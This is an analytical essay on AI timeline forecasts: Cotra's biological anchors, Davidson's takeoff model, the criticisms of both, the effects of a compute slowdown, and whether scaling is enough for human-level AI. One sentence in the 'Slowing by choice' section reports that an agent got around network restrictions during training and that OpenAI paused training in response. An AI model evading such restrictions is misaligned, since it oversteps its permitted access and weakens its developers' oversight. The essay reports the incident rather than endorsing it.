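The anchors below the medium-horizon one have 35 per cent of the weight, and the possibilities above it have another 35 per cent. The median is therefore near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, so 10^35 is a fair round number for the simplified example. The dates in the lower rows are much too early, because 15-fold annual growth would require impossibly large machines by then.

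### From a requirement to a probability for each year

Cotra next estimated when developers could afford each amount of compute. She expected a rapid increase until 2025 and slower growth afterwards, and started from a largest run in 2025 of about $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI summarises the trends she applied from there:

- **Algorithms:** the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
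- **Hardware:** the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling about a millionfold.
- **Spending:** the cost of the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the output of the largest economy.

Multiplying the yearly rates gives growth in effective compute of 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.4, or about 2.5-fold a year. For each year, the model takes the share of each anchor's distribution that lies below the affordable amount of compute, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results. This gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The probability passed 50 per cent in 2052, but Cotra gave 2050 as her median to avoid suggesting too much precision. For simplicity, she assumed that if the requirement exceeds all the anchors, transformative AI won't arrive this century.

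Other plausible inputs gave very different dates. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a forum post, lists Cotra's probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 18 per cent in her main version, 2 per cent with conservative inputs and 45 per cent with aggressive ones. The median date with conservative inputs was 2090.

Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised her probabilities of transformative AI to 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She now thought that less capable systems could be transformative and that training on short horizons might be enough. AI had also progressed faster than she expected. She also considered that regulation and the huge investments developers would need could cause delays.

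### Davidson's model of takeoff

Cotra's projection leaves out any help that AI gives to its own development. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, added it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked about takeoff speed, meaning how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them.

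The model gives each level of automation a requirement in effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, which speeds up further growth in three ways, according to *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*:

- AI earns more money, so investors pay for larger training runs.
- AI does part of the work of designing chips, so compute becomes cheaper.
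- AI does part of the work of improving algorithms.

In a simple case, the effect of automating research starts small and grows as AI takes over more tasks. Suppose research consists of many necessary tasks, AI does its share at almost no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks. Automating a share f of the tasks then multiplies research output by 1 ÷ (1 − f). Automating 20 per cent raises output 1.25-fold, automating half doubles it, and automating 90 per cent raises it tenfold.

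If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation, getting from one to the other would take seven years with effective compute growing a steady 3.6-fold a year. In Davidson's model it takes about three, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review in Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Including the feedback also moved the median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks from 2053 to 2043.

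The feedback changes the date less when growth is already faster. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research from the start of 2028 in the simplified example, algorithms would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, but effective compute would reach 10^35 only half a year sooner.

Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the final requirement, so criticism of the anchors applies to his model too. Epoch AI later published forecasts of the same form that don't rely on biology. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes the requirement from a separate framework and combines it with projections of investment, hardware and algorithms. Its default settings give a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

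### Do the anchors say anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach. He argued that brains and neural networks use computation differently, so engineers cannot infer how much they will need from the amount that evolution or a child needed. He also argued that new methods could change the requirement in ways that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress does not describe. Alexander compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could build in 1920, a change that extrapolating from earlier designs would not have predicted.

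Yudkowsky also pointed to the track record of such forecasts. Cotra had argued that her method would have given roughly 2050 in earlier years too, which she took as a sign of stability. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* paraphrases his reply as "It's never worked. It's never going to work." He thought that even if AGI were two years away, someone would publish a biological estimate putting it 30 years away.

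According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s, which is close to many current forecasts. Forecasters who start from hardware can disagree by decades, but they have not always kept pushing their dates back to stay thirty years away.

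*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also objects that the anchors' combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that Cotra spent little time on the trends that turn it into dates. The anchors' medians alone range from 10^28 to 10^41. Crossing that gap takes 33 years at Cotra's 2.5-fold annual growth, but only 11 years at 15-fold. The choice of anchor would therefore matter much less at the growth rates measured since than it did at hers.

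The blogger Nostalgebraist thought that the anchors distracted from a simpler assumption, that if hardware keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually have enough compute for almost any requirement, even a simulation of evolution. He also noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress came mostly from one paper about image classifiers.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticism of the report's details but still found it useful as a way to set limits on the date, as he argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On this reading, the evolution anchor gives a rough upper limit, because training a huge model by brute force is one way to build transformative AI, and a cleverer way would only bring the date forward. Cotra thought there was a 90 per cent chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. As evidence, she noted that AlphaStar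 had used less computation than past animals did in a single second. If evolution's efficiency were the right comparison, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

Karnofsky's defence only partly answers Yudkowsky. An upper limit far in the future is compatible with AGI in five years, which Yudkowsky thought possible. The limit also holds only if brute-force training works once the compute is available, and if there are enough data and suitable training environments. But many people in 2020 thought transformative AI this century was very unlikely, and even a loose upper limit is an argument against that view.

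### How the assumptions compare with the record

By 2026 Cotra's assumptions about the price and amount of compute looked good, and her assumption about algorithms looked poor.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | about 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, estimate) |
| FLOP per dollar of training cost, 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 4 to 8 × 10^17 (H100 at $1.50 to $3 an hour) |
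| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3x a year | about 1.3x a year |
| Growth in the cost of the largest run | 1.4x a year after 2025 | 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2024; unclear since |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x a year | 3x to 10x a year |

The compute projection was accurate while the largest runs grew more than a thousandfold. If spending and prices had followed her assumptions for one more year, the largest run of 2026 would have taken about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The rough minimum for GPT-6 Astra is between 6.5 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so it is too early to tell whether she underestimated spending on single runs after 2025, although cloud companies' total spending has grown much faster than 1.4-fold a year.

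Forecasters who expected less investment than Cotra did were further off than she was. In the 2022 XPT tournament, forecasters with good track records expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4 had already cost over $100 million in 2023, by Sam Altman's account. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their answers into Cotra's model and got a median date for transformative AI near 2090.

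Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study by OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody had built. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecasting model. Even the study's original rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too low.

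Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error in the date to this number. It reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data and found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, with compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms improving threefold. When he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

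The next table uses the simplified forecast to test that diagnosis. It starts from Cotra's 4 × 10^26 FLOP at the beginning of 2025, adds the algorithmic progress since 2020 and shows when effective compute reaches 10^35. It leaves out her limit on spending.

| Compute growth after 2025 | Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Date for 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x (Cotra) | 1.3x (Cotra) | 2045 |
| 1.9x (Cotra) | 3x | 2033 |
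| 5x | 1.3x (Cotra) | 2034 |
| 5x | 3x | 2030 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithmic progress removes 12 of the 15 years between the first and last dates, which supports Alexander's diagnosis. Faster compute growth would have had nearly the same effect, but only if fivefold growth continued for almost ten years.

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the simplified forecast would give a date in late 2026, but no system has yet had effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. So either the requirement is above 10^35, or effective compute has grown more slowly than fivefold growth in compute and tenfold algorithmic progress would imply. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for using single values for such rates. Using ranges would have given more weight to early dates.

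Alexander thinks the break with existing methods that Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Reasoning models changed how developers use compute, but they are still large neural networks trained with more and more of it. Yudkowsky was nevertheless right that 2050 was probably too late a date. He had argued that AI would arrive early, either because current methods succeeded quickly or because researchers looked for better ones in the meantime.

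Alexander also argues that the short-horizon anchor has failed, because current models can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and are still not AGI. But he confuses the length of the tasks a trained model can complete with Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience a model needs for one useful training signal. Models that learned mostly by predicting one token at a time can now do work that takes people hours, which is better evidence for short training horizons than against them.

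Effective compute, which counts algorithmic progress as well as raw FLOP, is a more direct test of the low anchors. The largest training runs of 2026 probably took around 10^27 FLOP. Threefold yearly algorithmic progress since 2020 multiplies that by roughly 1,000, to 10^30, which is a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median and a tenth of the short-horizon anchor's. If algorithms had instead improved sixfold a year, effective compute would be about 10^32, past both medians.

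## What happens to the forecasts if compute growth slows?

Slower compute growth would probably delay transformative AI by a few years, and by much longer if algorithmic progress slowed with it. In the simplified forecast, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches 10^35 FLOP around 2030. If growth falls to fourfold a year at the start of 2027, effective compute reaches that level around mid-2032. The most aggressive current forecasts would change least, because their milestones fall in 2027 or 2028, before most of the expected slowdown.

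### What present forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The project forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project gave slightly earlier dates.

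One of its methods extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. He assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months:

- Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings.
- At five months each, that is 21 months, so the date is about May 2028.
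- If each doubling took ten months, the date would be early 2030.

The five-month figure comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overrate their tools. Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of tasks models can complete, gave similar dates.

The AI Futures Project's full model does include a compute projection, and the group expects growth in compute and research staff to slow over time. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, said in August that they had not updated the input data since December 2025 and that he now expected more capital spending than he did then. The forecasts also assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", so they leave out pauses and regulation.

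The group moved its forecasts earlier again in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the change in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance that AI able to automate all AI research will exist in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and said he disagreed with the group, which apparently puts it above 50.

A simpler forecast extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and doubles it every 218 days. After eight doublings, in late 2029, the horizon would reach about 167 hours, or a month of work for one person.

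In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, a level the older trend would have reached only in September 2027. If the time horizon doubles every four months from there, models would be able to do one-month tasks around May 2027. This extrapolation does not model compute, so it holds only if whatever has driven the trend continues.

METR's time horizon measure also has problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the AI Futures model for depending too much on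 the time horizon trend. Changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling gets easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33.

Surveys and forecasting sites give later dates. In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system, which must be able to assemble a model car, in October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and forecasters with strong track records gave 2047. Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely, so the expert forecast implies about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

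| Forecast | Milestone | Latest date | Compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that automates all AI research | probably 2027 | explicit projection, slowing in later years |
| METR trend, extended | one-month tasks at 50% success | about May 2027 | past growth continues |
| Metaculus | weakly general AI | August 2028 | left to each forecaster |
| Metaculus | first general AI system | October 2032 | left to each forecaster |
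| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | left to each forecaster |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 | left to each forecaster |

The forecasts are for such different milestones that the gap of more than twenty years between their dates doesn't reflect disagreement about compute alone. But the earliest dates in the table depend on fast growth continuing for only another year or so, while the latest allow for decades of slower growth.

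### How much would slower compute delay longer tasks?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled a slowdown directly. In their model, a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments also need compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a laboratory's research compute, then after a short adjustment

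growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + s) × growth of research compute

Growth here means the logarithmic growth rate. γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and s measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates from about 2018 to 2025. If so, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

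They estimate γ at 0.454, so training with ten times as much compute and the same algorithms makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after they corrected for imbalances between model size and training data. But the curve flattened slightly for the largest models, and they inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

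To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, spending grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. They assumed that spending continues to grow at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
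|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slow compute growth. If each increase in compute also yields less progress than the one before, as the flattening curve suggests it might, even the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main results as a lower bound if returns diminish.

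This study's baseline is out of date because it uses the old doubling time of about seven months. If models reach one-month tasks in 2027, a slowdown that begins in 2028 would delay only longer tasks. The recent pace may not last, though. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that task length is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Kwa and colleagues also expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, but thought that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

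### The worked example with slower growth

The simplified forecast can be used to test how different slowdowns affect the date. If the growth of both compute and algorithms halves on a logarithmic scale, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, annual growth in effective compute falls from 15-fold to √15, or about fourfold. Training compute would then grow √5, or 2.2-fold, a year, which is about what AI companies could buy if capital spending kept growing 70 per cent a year.

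- From 2020 to the start of 2027, seven years of 15-fold growth raise GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to 5 × 10^31.
- Reaching 10^35 takes another factor of about 2,000.
- At fourfold a year, that takes ln 2,000 ÷ ln 4 = 5.5 years, so the date is about mid-2032.

Each extra year of 15-fold growth before the slowdown brings the date forward by just under a year. The growth rate after the slowdown matters more, especially if compute and algorithms slow together. The table varies the growth of training compute after the start of 2027 under two assumptions about algorithms.

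| Training compute from 2027 | Date if algorithms still improve 3x a year | Date if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year (no slowdown) | late 2029 | late 2029 |
| 3.6x (runs stop getting longer) | early 2030 | mid-2030 |
| 2.5x (growth in AI chip sales) | late 2030 | late 2031 |
| 1.3x (flat spending on the largest run) | mid-2032 | 2044 |
| 1x (no growth) | late 2033 | never |

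A moderate slowdown in compute growth delays the forecast arrival of transformative AI by a year or two, whether or not algorithms can keep improving without more compute. In a severe slowdown, the date depends almost entirely on whether they can. With flat spending, the forecast is 2032 if they can and 2044 if they cannot.

Errors in the estimated compute requirement also shift the forecast date more when growth is slower. At fourfold annual growth, raising the requirement a thousandfold adds five years, compared with two and a half at the faster rate, and moves the date to 2037.

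The example probably starts too high as well. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would put the largest training run at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the start of 2027, but the largest runs of 2026 probably used closer to 10^27. If we start from that figure and still assume that algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the date is early 2031 at 15-fold annual growth and late 2034 at fourfold annual growth.

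### Why the yearly probability would fall

Limits on electricity, money and the laboratories' share of the world's chips could each start to slow the growth of training compute between about 2028 and 2032. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the probability of it arriving in each following year should be lower, because developers would be trying new levels of compute more slowly.

Suppose a forecaster thinks training transformative AI will require between 10^32 and 10^42 FLOP and gives each factor of ten in that range a 10 per cent chance. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it rises by about 1.2 factors of ten annually, so each year has a 12 per cent chance of reaching the requirement. That annual chance falls to 6 per cent if growth is fourfold and to 4 per cent if it is 2.5-fold.

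The AI Futures Project's forecasts give an Automated Coder a lower chance of arriving in each year after 2030 than in each year before it. Its August model gave Halstead a 70 per cent chance of one by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, which he lowered to 60 and 80 because the model seemed overconfident. His figures put about 18 percentage points in each year before 2030 and only 4 in each of the next five. If the milestone has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving within a year still falls from about 24 per cent before 2030 to 13 per cent after. Slower compute explains only part of that drop, since if the milestone had not arrived by 2030, that would also be evidence that the task is harder than the model assumes.

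Transformative AI would still be possible if compute growth slowed, since even flat spending would keep adding chips. Growth may also last longer than these limits suggest. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current trends can feasibly continue to 2030. It considers changes in how society coordinates AI development, such as a shift in investor sentiment, among the most credible reasons the trends might break before then.

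### Will AI researchers make up for missing compute?

Toby Ord expects the slowdown to begin sooner. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his writing on compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This fits his argument that developers have nearly exhausted the cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning.

Forecasters who expect fast progress reply that AI systems are beginning to do the research themselves. Their best evidence is METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although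 Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

An acceleration of that size could offset a moderate slowdown in compute growth. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, or 1.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, to keep effective compute growing 15-fold a year.

But METR measured the acceleration at a company whose spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI researchers would do if chips for experiments became scarce. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI researchers could not replace the missing compute at all, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. The fast forecasters assume that they could replace much of it. The two right-hand columns of the table above show how much the forecasts depend on which assumption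 is closer to the truth.

Other recent measurements give the fast forecasters less support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly where a program can check the answer but did worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Choosing good experiments also takes judgement, and it matters more when compute is short.

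*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. It found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Four months is a short period, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

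### Slowing by choice

Developers also slowed some training deliberately in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI paused all other training in which its most capable models use tools. By late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

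Pauses of this length barely affect the forecasts. Two weeks without any progress would leave effective compute about 10 per cent below the 15-fold trend and delay the date by two weeks. The real delay could be smaller, because suppliers keep delivering chips during a pause and a developer can use them when training resumes. A lasting fall in growth to fourfold a year would delay the date by more than two and a half years.

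Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries. If superintelligence also required 10^35 FLOP, effective compute could grow only about 1.8-fold a year from 2027 without reaching that level before 2040. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, training compute would have to shrink by 40 per cent annually. If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, training compute could still grow 1.4-fold a year. A policy that limits only chips therefore has to be far stricter if algorithmic research can continue without them.

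The AI Futures Project has since changed its model to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to estimate the effects of policies that reduce compute. Its published dates still don't account for such policies, so they would be too early if there were a binding agreement, as Mowshowitz also points out.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to coordinate the speed of progress, which would require an agreed way to measure it. OpenAI has proposed using pretraining perplexity, according to Mowshowitz. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls as a model predicts text better. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower it from about 7.2 to 6.8. Unlike a limit on chips alone, a limit on perplexity would restrain gains from better pretraining algorithms as well as from larger pretraining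 runs. But developers could still put more compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which have produced much of the recent progress.

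## Is scaling compute enough to reach human-level AI?

Compute alone is probably not enough, and the companies that train the largest models no longer rely only on scaling it. The strongest models of 2026 combined larger training runs with new training methods, better data and software tools, but they still failed at much ordinary office work. It is unclear whether a few more years of this approach would be enough to reach human-level AI.

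People defend three different claims under the name of scaling, and often cite evidence for one in support of another:

- Scale alone: developers could reach human-level AI by training today's kind of model with far more compute and data.
- Scale and engineering: more compute would be enough together with improvements of the kind laboratories already make, such as better data, more reinforcement learning and tools that let a model run code.
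- New ideas: today's models lack some ability that neither compute nor steady engineering will supply. Researchers still have to discover how to provide it, though large computers may help them do so.

Compute-based forecasts include algorithmic progress in effective compute, so they don't require scale alone to be enough. They do assume that human-level AI doesn't depend on a missing idea. If it does, developers could reach the required compute on schedule and still have to wait for a discovery.

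### The case for scaling

The best-known argument for scaling is in Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote that general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten all others over 70 years of AI research. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so they improve their programs by building in human knowledge. That helps for a few years, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that uses more of it overtakes them. In 1997 the chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

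The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He objected that people had designed the networks behind the recent successes in image recognition and labelled their training images, so human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the work. Sutton's argument also depends on falling computing prices, which account for only a small part of the recent growth in training compute.

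The essayist Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 came out in 2020, makes the bolder claim that large networks trained on enough varied data develop general abilities because these are the easiest way to lower their error. Gwern used this to explain why GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger than its predecessor, did not show the diminishing returns that most people, including Gwern, had expected. In the strong version of the hypothesis, researchers need only find one design that scales and train ever larger versions of it. In the weak version, compute matters, but people still have to work out the algorithms of intelligence piece by piece. Two years later, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* concluded that the hypothesis had held up.

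The GPT-3-era post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would only get better at text that sounds like abstract reasoning. That looks wrong now, since OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. But OpenAI also trained Astra with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so it is not simply the larger language model the post described.

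The laboratories' current position is closest to the view that progress comes from scale and engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of research and to large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as intended). Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held the view he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter little and progress depends on a few inputs such as compute, the quantity and quality of data, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the creation of AGI that "it might be about this model", meaning Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

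### What the critics say is missing

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, which test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised deep learning for many years. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. Each identifies a different gap. Sutton, despite his essay, has also become a critic of language models.

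| Critic | Missing ability | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | learning a new kind of task from a few examples | Nobody can design tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI cannot do. |
| LeCun | a world model, which predicts how actions change the physical world | A scaled-up language model learns a physical skill as quickly as a person, such as driving after about 20 hours of practice. |
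| Marcus | reliability | AI passes three of the five tests he set for 2029, which include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. |
| Sutskever and Sutton | learning on the job | A model in everyday use gets steadily better at its work, as a new employee does. |

Chollet and Marcus proposed their own tests. The other two conditions follow from the comparisons with people that LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton use.

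### Learning from few examples

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and practice. On this definition, playing chess well after millions of training games is weak evidence of intelligence. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

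According to Chollet, language models grew about 50,000-fold after 2019, while their score on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark rose only from zero to about 10 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76 per cent in December 2024, and 88 per cent when it used 172 times as much compute on each puzzle. Chollet accepted this as a real advance but attributed it to the new method. This is the best evidence that scale alone is not enough, because the growth in pretraining had raised the score only slightly.

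ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, the competition's winning score rose from 24.03 per cent that year to 91.25 per cent in 2026. Faisal attributes the gains to symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules, and to systems that adapt during the test. The winning programs can run offline, so they do not use the largest closed models while solving puzzles, although their makers may have used such models to prepare them.

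ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. Frontier models scored about 0.5 per cent at best when the test came out, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra got two very different results, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists by how much reasoning the model did:

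| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what information it keeps between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. More reasoning lowered the total cost with both harnesses because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

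*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the software, which is only partly right. The harness improved Astra's memory but did not supply the solutions, and human players also remember their own reasoning. The lower score, 62.7 per cent, is better for comparing companies because rival developers cannot use OpenAI's harness. The higher score is more relevant to whether a current AI system can learn an unfamiliar game. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

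ARC Prize does not claim that this proves AGI, and these games have fixed rules and no outside world. By Chollet's criterion, the question stays open as long as test designers can find new gaps. But ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model came close to solving it, ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months if the Provider Adapter score counts.

### World models

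LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In a 2024 interview he compared a language model's training data with what a child sees:

- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds.
- At about 20 megabytes a second, the optic nerves have delivered 1.2 × 10^15 bytes.
- A model trained on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each has received 2 × 10^13 bytes, less than a fiftieth as much.

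LeCun's comparison between the visual data a child takes in and the text used to train language models is weaker than it looks. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what arrived a moment before, and children born blind still develop ordinary intelligence. His argument about planning is stronger. A system that can't predict the consequences of an action has to try it to find out. He wants networks that predict an abstract summary of what happens next in a scene, instead of the next word.

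ARC Prize found that Astra, a descendant of the models LeCun criticises, turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan moves. That is a kind of world model, though only for very simple worlds. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, beat other frontier models and most systems built specifically to control robots in a simulated test with a two-armed robot, in an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic's Alex Albert commented that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too".

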